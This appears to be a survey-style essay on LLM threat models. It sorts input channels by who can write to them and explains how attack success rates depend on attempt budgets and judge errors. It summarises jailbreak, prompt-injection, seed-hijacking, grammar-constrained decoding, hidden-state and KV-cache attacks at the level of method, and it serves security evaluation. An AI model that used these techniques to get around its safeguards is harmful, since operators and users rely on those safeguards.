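# Which input channels an adversary controls, and how threat models should count them

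## What an input channel is and what a threat model says about it

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates a continuation, one token at a time. The text a user types into a chatbot is often a small part of what the model processes. The software around the model adds instructions from the company that built the product, the earlier conversation, results from search engines and other programs, files, images and a few numerical settings. Each of these is an input channel, which is a route by which content or settings reach a model and can change its output. Different people write to different channels, and one of those people may be an attacker.

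Well-built conventional software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives both in one sequence. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses in language model applications to this fact. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

### A model call as a function

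Researchers write a single call to a model in several ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use L(P; φ): a prompt P goes into a system L under a configuration φ, which covers the system prompt, the sampling settings and the like. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) deals with agents, meaning models that call tools and act on the results, and uses y = F(q, C), where q is the user's request and C is whatever tools and outside services add to it. Both notations do their job, but both lump together inputs that different people write. Spelled out further, a call looks like this:

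$$y = M(s, h, u, t, d, v, z;\ \phi, r)$$

Here s is the system prompt, h the conversation history, u the user's message, t the tool outputs, d the retrieved documents, v the images, z the latent state (numerical values inside the model, such as embeddings and hidden states), φ the sampling settings, and r the seed (the number that starts the pseudorandom generator). If none of these change, the output doesn't change either, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, define the function M, so someone who poisons the training data or fine-tunes the model changes M rather than its inputs.

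The developer or operator of a product normally writes the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and which the model is trained to prioritize over the user's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, divides this layer into "system" messages, which only OpenAI can write, and "developer" messages, which come from customers building on its API. Those customers may not know that a system message is present.

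Whoever makes the API call controls the whole conversation history, including the messages attributed to the user and the model. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never generated. A user message may not come from the end user either, because the same OpenAI document describes the user role both as a place for end users' input and as a catch-all for data an application supplies to the model.

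Programs return tool outputs, but strangers often write the text in them, as when a browsing tool returns a web page. Retrieved documents come from whoever wrote the material in the database. Images come from users and from people who send things to them. The serving software computes the latent state as it runs, so no one enters it directly. That state can persist, however, and *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) warns that cached content can re-enter processing without a fresh check. The application or the model provider normally picks the sampling settings and the seed, though some services let the caller change the temperature (how random each token choice is) or make particular tokens more or less likely.

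The user of a plain chatbot doesn't write the system prompt and usually doesn't choose the settings. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to deployed systems, says that this user fully controls what the model receives, which is too strong if taken literally. The claim is roughly right as a contrast with applications that rewrite the user's request or agents that fetch material on their own.

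### Write access, knowledge, attempts and success

Write access is the ability to choose or alter what arrives through a channel, as opposed to reading it. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, write access and budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses an older formula, "goals, knowledge, and capabilities", and argues that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. But "capabilities" has to cover both the channels an attacker can write to and the number of tries, which vary independently.

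For generative models, NIST defines an attacker's capabilities as control over inputs. An attacker with query access can send messages to the model. An attacker with resource control can modify documents or web pages that the model will later ingest. The other two capabilities are control of the training data and the model's parameters.

What an adversary knows about a model is separate from which input channels it controls. White-box access means seeing the model's weights and internal values, and black-box access means seeing only its outputs. NIST's definition of white-box also includes the training data and architecture, with a range of gray-box cases between white-box and black-box. Researchers often test defences against white-box attackers because that setting allows the strongest attacks, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*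 (2025) explains.

An attacker's ability to write input is separate from their ability to see the system, and they can have either without much of the other. The attacker in *ContextLeak* (2026) publishes a malicious tool, writing the name and description that the victim's agent loads. This attacker does not know the victim's request, the conversation so far or the other installed tools, and need not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker compensates by using the same agent as an ordinary customer and practising on invented users. This is an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker revises it in response to how the target behaves, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

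The number of tries enters through the measurement. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Suppose a test has n scenarios and the attacker gets k tries at each (k is the attempt budget), and let x<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if try j at scenario i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then:

$$\text{ASR per attempt} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{ASR per scenario} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\, x_{ij}$$

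If each try at a scenario independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With p at 1% and 392 tries, that probability is 98%.

The average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is not enough to calculate the ASR per scenario, which also depends on how the chance of success varies between scenarios. With an ASR of 20% per attempt and 49 tries, practically every scenario succeeds at least once if each has the same 20% chance. If half have a 40% chance and half have none, the ASR per scenario cannot exceed 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in Llama 2, an open-weight model family from 2023. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts that succeeded at least once climbed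 as temperature rose, because more prompts moved from no chance to a small one. In another run, they repeated unmodified harmful prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% on the same model for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's restrictions. The two teams judged success with different software, so the five-point gap is not strong evidence that the jailbreaks worked better.

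Success needs a definition, and then something has to apply it, usually another model acting as judge. Chouldechova and colleagues work out what a judge's errors do. If α is the true rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It nonetheless reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its mistakes lean in different directions. The goal itself can be badly chosen as well. One widely used set of "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it has broken no reasonable rule.

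A published comparison on Llama 2 reported attack success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues object that Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per prompt, across 49 settings, and counted as a success if any one of them worked, while GCG got a single response. The methods also assume different attackers. Generation Exploitation requires write access to the sampling settings and leaves the prompt unchanged, while GCG requires write access to the prompt, plus white-box access to some model to search for the text it appends. GCG may be more useful to the typical user of a chatbot website, despite its lower score. That user cannot change the sampling settings but could paste in a GCG text that someone else had found on an open model, since NIST notes that such texts can transfer between models.

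### The user as attacker and the user as victim

Sometimes the attacker is the user. NIST calls this a direct prompting attack, and its usual purpose is misuse, which means getting the model to help with something its developer has forbidden. In other cases the user is the victim of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in content that the model processes for the user.

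*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) studies misuse of agents that operate a phone. The harmful goal in its tests comes from the user, so the question is whether the agent should refuse. The paper distinguishes this from text injected into a product description or a notification, which is external to the user's goal and tests whether the agent can resist it. *What Guides the Agent?* instead assumes that the user is trusted, that tools and outside services are untrustworthy, and that the agent is "honest but vulnerable".

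So the user's message is the hostile channel in a misuse threat model and the safe one in an injection threat model, even when the software is the same. The product description is only background in a misuse test but may be the whole attack in an injection test. The defences differ too. A model that obeyed its user in everything and ignored instructions from anywhere else would resist every injected instruction but fail every misuse test. A low ASR against one kind of attacker is therefore poor evidence about the other.

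Write access is also distinct from authority, which concerns whose instructions the model ought to follow. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users' and by default gives no authority to tool outputs, quoted text or images. The owner of a web page can still write any instructions they like on it, and testing is needed to find out whether the model ignores them as the ranking requires.

Threat models include assumptions about which machinery can be trusted, as well as which people. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, assumes that the operating system, the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs the model are sound. This is defensible in a study of hostile outside content, but it also assumes that the attacker cannot reach the latent state, so the study's results cannot show that the latent state is safe.

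### An office email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that summarises their mail, searches the web and drafts replies. The assistant has seven input channels. One is the KV cache, which stores attention values so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text.

| Channel | Who normally writes it | Can an outsider write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The firm that built the assistant | No |
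| User message | The employee | No |
| Email bodies | Anyone who has the employee's address | Yes |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the site | Yes |
| Attached images | Whoever sends the email | Yes |
| Seed | The model provider's server | No |
| KV cache | The model provider's serving software | No |

An outsider can write to three of the seven channels. The entry for the KV cache is "no" because write access here means setting values directly, which an outsider cannot do. An outsider can still influence the cache, because the software computes it from all the text it processes, including any email the outsider sends.

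A usable threat model for this outsider would specify a goal, knowledge and a budget as well as the three channels. The goal might be to make the assistant forward a confidential message to an outside address, with success counted only if the message leaves the company, not if the assistant just drafts it. The outsider might have black-box knowledge of the assistant and a purchased copy to practise on. The budget might be ten emails before somebody in the office notices.

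If the attacker is instead an employee who wants help writing a fraudulent letter to a customer, the user message becomes the obvious channel to use. The outsider could not control that channel, and the company had good reason to trust it. The employee can also control email bodies and attached images by sending a message to their own inbox.

### Naming the channels left out

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, says that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. Readers can apply this rule only if researchers state what their attacker could not do.

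Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, do this well. They wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories, each with a harmful request buried in it, and asked models to analyse the plot. Their attacker can send one text prompt, once, and cannot alter the system instructions or decoding parameters, hold a conversation, see or change the model's intermediate states, or use images, code or tools. Across 26 models, most of them from 2025, the ASR was 71.3%, ranging by model family from 47.5% for Anthropic's to about 91% for Qwen and Llama. Because the attacker gets only one try, the rate per attempt is the same as the rate per scenario. However, the section headed "Attacker Objectives and Knowledge" describes only the objectives, not what the attacker knows. In the email assistant, their attacker is the employee, who controls only the user message. The 71.3%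 is therefore worrying for the employer, but it doesn't measure what an outsider could do with an email.

Schwarz allows an attacker with black-box access to use text, images and code in principle, but tests only text. For attacks through images, Schwarz gives the model the words that text-recognition software would plausibly have extracted from the picture, and labels this as a substitution. This tests whether the model obeys the words once it receives them, but not whether they would have reached it intact through an image.

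*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an October paper on how reasoning goes wrong inside a model, has the longest list of exclusions. Its "prompt-channel adversary" controls the user prompt and the task context but cannot modify the weights, decoding code or sampling parameters, or see hidden states. The threat model also excludes poisoned training data and compromised tools or retrieval systems. Ding and colleagues inspect hidden states, but only after the model has generated its answer, and they state that this white-box access belongs to the analyst, not the attacker. Many papers do not state that distinction. Ding and colleagues also define success more broadly than Bisconti and colleagues do. They count an attack as successful if it turns a refusal into even partial compliance or makes a correct answer wrong. Their threat model gives no attempt budget.

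"Prompt channel" covers more than one route. The attacker may insert, among other things, "retrieval decoys", which are misleading passages of the sort a search might return, but the retrieval system itself is off limits. The attacker can therefore imitate a retrieved document but cannot plant one. In the email assistant, an employee could imitate a retrieved document by pasting a fake search result into the user message. An outsider would have to plant one by putting the passage on a web page and waiting for the assistant to fetch it.

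## Random seeds and starting noise

A language model's reply depends on chance as well as on its prompt. In the email assistant, the provider's server picks the seed, so neither the outsider nor the employee can set it, but both can try again for a different reply. An attacker with more access might choose the seed, and one who tampered with the serving software could replace the random numbers one at a time. These powers differ greatly in which replies they let an attacker obtain.

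### How a model picks a token

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The serving software divides the scores ℓ by the temperature τ and turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

It then usually truncates the list. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. The software rescales what is left so that it sums to 1 and lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with an interval as long as its probability. Finally the generator supplies a random number u, and the software picks the token t whose interval contains it:

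$$F(t-1) \le u < F(t), \qquad F(t) = \sum_{i \le t} p_i$$

Suppose three tokens survive truncation at the start of a reply: "I" with probability 0.70, "Sorry" with 0.25 and "Sure" with 0.05. Their intervals run from 0 to 0.70, from 0.70 to 0.95 and from 0.95 to 1. If u is 0.31 the reply begins with "I", and if u is 0.97 it begins with "Sure". The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and the software draws another number. (Some software draws a number for every surviving token and compares them, which gives the same probabilities.)

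A pseudorandom generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token, so the seed should make no difference. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this by putting 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1.0. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to rounding in the graphics processors' arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, so chance seems to matter most where the model's training left the rules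 vague.

### Drawing again

Anyone who can resend a request can get a new random draw. If each try succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, because all k fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. For any small chance p per try, the number is about 3/p. Repeating a request takes no skill. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, and a judge model rated at least one reply as successful for half of them. A cruder test, which only looks for refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes, but it also counts gibberish as a success.

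The formula fails if the attempts aren't independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 draws of a fixed prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed seed were one attempt repeated, varying only with how the server batched requests, and it recommends checking what share of the responses are distinct. Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker learns from each failure, which improves the attacker's odds. The judge's mistakes accumulate too. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, independently each time, then a prompt that never produces anything harmful has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 100 attempts.

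The chance of success also differs between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by drawing each request's p from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For large k they obtain

$$\text{ASR per scenario} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}$$

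where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With a single p, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks exponentially. With a mixture it shrinks as a power of k, which is much slower, because the easy requests fall first and the stubborn ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the same pattern in repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems.

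The parameter a sets how fast an attack improves with more tries, and it differs between attacks. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that did worse on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error below two percentage points, compared with twelve points for a simpler method. Their model still assumes that tries at the same request are independent.

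"Trying again" can also mean either rewording the prompt or drawing another reply to the same wording. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) counts rewordings separately from the replies drawn for each. Sampling one wording a hundred times is a poor use of a hundred-try budget if that wording has almost no chance of working.

### Choosing the seed

Suppose that one seed in a million makes a model comply with a harmful prompt that it otherwise refuses. A user who can only retry with random seeds needs a million requests on average, and has a 63% chance of succeeding within the first million. If the user has an identical copy of the model and the live system accepts a seed from the caller, the user can search for a working seed on the copy and then send the live system a single request. If each processor generates one reply per second, a million tries take about twelve days on one processor, or under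 three hours on a hundred.

The provider sees only one request, so rate limits and alarms for repeated refusals do nothing against this attacker. An evaluation that counts attempts on the live system would record one attempt and miss the million others made elsewhere.

The attack depends on an identical copy, so the user has to match the model, the full prompt (including any system prompt), the sampling settings and the software. Different hardware can round differently, which may shift the edge of an interval past u, and one changed token alters every probability after it. If the live system reproduces the offline result only half the time, the user needs two requests on average instead of one. If the provider picks the seed and keeps it hidden, the search is useless. Without a copy of the model, setting the seed gives the user no advantage over drawing again, since each new seed is just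 another try.

A user who runs the seed search on an exact copy of the system already has the harmful text when the search succeeds. They need the live system only for something the copy lacks, such as access to tools, private data or a company's name on the reply. Seed search is therefore a bigger worry for an agent that can act than for a chatbot that only gives out information.

Choosing the seed also doesn't let an adversary produce every possible output. Many generators accept a 32-bit seed, which allows about 4.3 billion values. If a random seed has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, about 4,300 of those values would produce it. If the chance is one in a trillion, there is only about a 0.4% chance that any of them would.

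### Writing the random stream

The limit on seeds disappears if the attacker can set the random numbers directly. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, SeedHijack. The attacker compromises the random number generator inside the serving software, for instance through a tampered library. At each step, the compromised code reads the final token probabilities and returns a number in the interval that selects the token the attacker wants. The attack does not change the prompt, the weights or the probabilities.

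They tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 20 prompts and three seeds under each of nine combinations of temperature and top-p. Every token matched the attacker's chosen text, the criterion for success, in 538 of 540 trials (99.6%). In the other two, the target token had a probability below about one in ten million, and its interval was too narrow for the software's 32-bit arithmetic. All 720 trials succeeded on four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions or to reason.

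The high rates are unsurprising, because a number inside a token's interval selects that token by definition, and the researchers aimed only at tokens with a non-negligible probability. The attack demands a lot of access. The attacker needs code running inside the inference process, and anyone with that could often change the output in simpler ways. According to You and colleagues, the method's advantage is stealth, since someone who inspects the weights, the inputs or the probabilities will find nothing wrong. But a run of very unlikely tokens would look odd to anyone who scored the finished text with the same model.

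Predicting the random numbers gives an adversary less power than setting them, because prediction alone doesn't change any tokens. For example, anyone who observes 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister, a common generator, can reconstruct its whole internal state and compute every later number.

As a defence, You and colleagues replaced the software generator with a hardware device that measures quantum noise. SeedHijack, which had succeeded in all 100 trials without the device, failed in all 100 with it. But they stored 50 million of the device's numbers in a file for the sampler to read. An attacker who controls the inference process could presumably swap those numbers too, so the defence depends on protecting the path from the device to the sampler.

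The same group also attacked watermarks, which are statistical patterns that let a provider recognise its model's text later. The watermarks they attacked use a secret key to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, usually afresh at each step, and make the green ones more likely. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which that count exceeds the one expected by chance. In *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker again tampers with the random number library, this time to push chosen words such as brand names into the text while leaving the watermark in place.

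On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model, the average z-score for long texts rose from 22.99 to 55.61 when the attacker knew the key and to 26.29 when they didn't. The chosen words rose from 22% of the text to about 60% in both cases. None of six statistical detectors flagged the result, although a provider that knew its usual z-scores might well notice one that had more than doubled.

Two problems make this result hard to use. The threat model gives the attacker control of only the random numbers, but the published algorithm also multiplies the probabilities of the chosen words before each draw, which is a stronger power. The figures for the attacker without the key also conflict. The watermark keeps 12.5% of its strength according to the text but 114% according to a table, under what should be the same settings, so it is unclear whether the watermark survives that version of the attack.

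### What a low average rate leaves out

Every token that survives truncation has an interval of random numbers that selects it, so an attacker who writes the stream can produce any sequence of surviving tokens. If a harmful reply has 50 tokens, each with a 5% chance given the tokens before it, the chance of sampling that exact reply is 0.05<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>65</sup>. An evaluation based on sampling would never find this reply, though the attacker could produce it on the first try.

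The attacker may not have to force all 50 tokens. *Strategic Deflection* (2025) describes earlier research finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Once the opening is compliant, the model may well continue on its own.

Truncation does offer some protection, because a discarded token has no interval and no random number can select it. But even strict truncation leaves a vast number of replies. If ten tokens survive at each step, a reply of 20 tokens can take 10<sup>20</sup> forms, as Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, calculate. How rare a harmful reply can be and still be within reach depends on the attacker's control:

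| What the attacker controls | Harmful replies within practical reach |
|---|---|
| k retries | Those with a combined probability of roughly 1/k or more |
| A 32-bit seed, with an identical copy to search | Those with a combined probability of roughly one in 4 billion or more |
| The random stream | Any made of tokens that survive truncation |

Lin and colleagues propose replacing the average with a test they call the jailbreak oracle problem, which is to determine whether any single harmful reply has a probability above some threshold, given a model, a prompt and its decoding settings. Their program, Boa, first samples replies in the ordinary way. If it finds no such reply, it searches the tree of possible continuations, starting with the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. Random sampling is bad at finding harmful replies because it keeps returning to the likely branches, which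 lead to refusals in well-trained models. If Boa finds a harmful reply above the threshold, the answer is yes, but if it finds none, there could still be one in the part of the tree it didn't search.

Their threshold applies to each possible reply separately, so it doesn't quite match the risk from retries. If a million harmful wordings each have a one-in-a-billion chance, the chance of getting any of them is one in a thousand per attempt, and an attacker who retries a few thousand times will probably get one. The chance of a harmful reply per attempt is the right measure for that attacker, but it gives no assurance against someone who writes the random number stream.

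### Starting noise in image generators

Most of this carries over to diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. A diffusion model starts with an array of random numbers, called the starting noise, and removes noise step by step until an image that fits the prompt is left. The seed determines that array, so changing the seed can change the whole image.

Sometimes there are few enough possible seeds to try every one. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, found that the reference software for Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew its seed from only 100,000 values. Several other popular tools relied on a generator in PyTorch, a machine learning library, that uses only the lowest 32 bits of the seed when it runs on a CPU. By trying all the possibilities, they could recover the seeds of about 95% of the images they studied from a public sharing site, in about 140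 minutes each. They then used the seed to help reconstruct the secret prompt. The attacker is again reading the seed rather than setting it, and must know which model made the image.

It also doesn't mean that an attacker could find a harmful seed in 140 minutes. That pace is roughly half a million seeds per second, far too fast to generate an image for each. An attacker who wants a particular kind of image would have to generate the images, and at one per second, trying all 32-bit seeds on one machine would take 136 years.

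An adversary who can write the array itself has far more options than one who can only choose the seed. *Breaking Free* (Kotyan, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes EvoSeed, an attack that adjusts the starting noise until the model produces a picture that still fits the prompt but fools a separate image classifier. The largest array its search could handle in a reasonable time measured 96 × 96 × 4, which is 36,864 values. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these values take up more than a million bits, compared with 32 for the seed, so seeds can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrays.

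EvoSeed runs for up to 100 rounds. In each round, it tries a batch of small changes to the noise, generates the images and moves towards the changes that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Kotyan and colleagues limited how far any noise value could move from its starting point. On 10,000 small test images, with several classifiers, a limit of 0.1 gave success rates of 68% to 86%, and a limit of 0.3 gave 94% to nearly 100%. They also show pictures that passed filters for inappropriate content, but give no success rate for these.

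Kotyan and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it needs no weights. A formal definition by Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, would class it differently. They write an adversary against an image model M as

$$\mathcal{A}(T, P, Z)$$

T is any change the adversary first makes to the model M, such as fine-tuning, and M′ = T(M) is the resulting model. Each round of the attack draws a prompt p from a distribution P and starting noise z from a distribution Z, then generates the image M′(p, z). The adversary wins if the image has the properties they wanted. Every adversary chooses P freely. A white-box adversary also chooses T and Z, while a black-box adversary normally can't change the model and has to accept the default noise.

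This notation can express all three degrees of control. Under the default Z, the adversary can only redraw the noise. Choosing a seed puts all of Z's probability on one array that the generator can produce, and full write access lets the adversary put it on any array. The definition is weak in tying the choice of noise to white-box access. That makes sense for models that people download, but a hosted service could accept a seed or a whole array without revealing any weights.

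Researchers studied this channel before diffusion models became common, in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, computed inputs that made GANs produce pictures unlike anything in their training data. A generator of celebrity faces, for example, produced pictures that weren't faces. In tests on smaller generators, at least 99% of such inputs also passed statistical checks for genuine random noise, so screening the noise would not have stopped them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a 2021 survey by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, lists this input among the parts of a GAN open to attack.

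Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, considered an attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in a GAN and then gives the model away. They graded the attacker's later control over the input, from full control, to control of some values, to control or knowledge of the seed, to none. The inputs that trigger the behaviour can have zero probability under normal sampling, in which case no amount of ordinary testing would reveal the behaviour. An attacker could still reach those inputs by publishing example code that sets the random number generator to a state that produces them.

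### Other settings a caller can change

Callers can often influence sampling by changing the probabilities rather than the random numbers. Temperature is the bluntest way to do this. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1, doubling the temperature raises the second to about 9%, and halving it lowers the second to about 0.01%. A higher temperature makes rare outputs more likely but doesn't necessarily make the average reply more harmful. In Larsen's tests, the share of replies that fully complied was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, possibly because more of them were incoherent.

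A token bias, which adds a fixed amount to the score of a chosen token, is more precise. Adding 10 at temperature 1 raises a token's probability from 0.1% to about 96%. Attackers can use this to favour compliant openings or suppress words typical of refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* that earlier attacks that manipulate token probabilities needed either the model's weights or the numerical probabilities. Their method works through services that return only text, provided the caller can sample repeatedly and supply the beginning of the model's reply. It steers only a few positions because they found that most of the large probability changes in a successful attack occur at a small number of tokens.

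Forced output formats can give the caller even more control. Many services let a developer require that replies follow a template or a formal grammar, so that other software can read them. At each step, the serving software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. This is a form of truncation in which the caller chooses which tokens are removed. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) explains that this changes the set of possible outputs without changing the prompt or the weights. If the format allows only one token at some point, the model produces it whatever the random number is. An ordinary customer who can write the format therefore gets part of the control that an attacker using SeedHijack gets by tampering with a library.

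Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, call the format the "control plane" and the prompt and reply the "data plane". They tested attacks through the format on 13 models. The strongest divides the harmful request between the format and a harmless-looking prompt, so a filter that reads only one misses part of the request. On leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this attack succeeded 94.3% to 99.5% of the time across five sets of harmful requests. A guard that checked the prompt and the format together still let 75.8% of the attacks succeed.

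## Embeddings, hidden states and caches

An attacker with write access to the latent state can change the model's intermediate results without touching the prompt, the settings or the random numbers. Hosted services don't normally let users enter intermediate results, so much of this channel is open only to insiders. But serving software increasingly stores parts of the latent state and reuses them, sometimes for a different customer, which lets some ordinary input reach this channel.

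### How text becomes latent state

The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer then computes a new list for every token from the lists of that token and all earlier ones:

$$h_i^{(1)} = E[x_i], \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{Block}_l\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}\big)$$

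Here x<sub>i</sub> is the token at position i, E is the embedding table, and h<sub>i</sub><sup>(l)</sup> is the token's hidden state as it enters layer l. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into scores for the next token.

Tokens influence each other through attention. From each hidden state, a layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each with d numbers. Token t then receives a weighted average of the values up to its own position:

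$$\sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

A token's key determines how much later tokens attend to it, and its value determines what information they get from it. Neither changes as the text grows, so the software stores both in the KV cache. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token.

An attacker who can write to the embeddings can feed the model vectors that need not match any token. Researchers call these soft prompts, and they are easier to optimise than text because they can be adjusted in tiny steps. Writing to the hidden states requires code that runs in the middle of the computation. The KV cache stays in memory between steps and sometimes between requests, so an attacker might alter it in storage, redirect a read, or get the server itself to compute and store misleading values.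 The last is possible because, beyond the first layer, a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. For example, the cached values for "refund" differ depending on whether the word follows a shop's returns policy or an instruction to lie about that policy.

### Attackers inside the serving system

Xing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak*, wrote to hidden states directly. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and structure. At selected layers and tokens, they replaced the harmful request's hidden state with a mixture of the two:

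$$\tilde{h} = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The attack tunes α for each selected layer to make compliance more likely and refusal less likely, without changing the request text or the model's weights. Across five open-weight models and four sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 94.1%. It fell to 27.5% when the harmless requests were paired at random, so disturbing the hidden states doesn't by itself account for the result. The attack also redraws tokens that would complete a standard refusal phrase, which requires write access to the sampler as well. The ASR without that step, 86.7%, is the fairer figure for this channel.

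Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who either has compromised the software that runs the model or is a researcher who controls it. Their threat model excludes someone who can only send requests to a protected service, and they don't present their results as an estimate of what is feasible in deployment.

Cached values are more exposed than hidden states because they outlast a single step. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, assume an attacker who can read and write the cache in storage, or while it moves between a secure processor and an accelerator. They asked Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the reply, they overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache with values that the same model had computed for a text about the life cycle of a star.

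They also varied the timing, the maximum length of the reply and the layers affected, for a total of 324 configurations. The topic clearly changed in 64 of them, all of which overwrote every layer. Overwriting a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Their grid of settings implies that 108 configurations overwrote every layer, so the attack worked in about 59% of those.

The attacker had little control over the resulting reply. In one set of runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, when 25% of the cache was replaced, the reply stayed on coffee for a long stretch before moving to stars. Replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Replacing 75% changed the topic at once, but the reply still ended with a table of espresso variables. Ganesh and colleagues used one prompt and one replacement topic, both harmless, so their results don't indicate how often such an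 attacker could get past a refusal.

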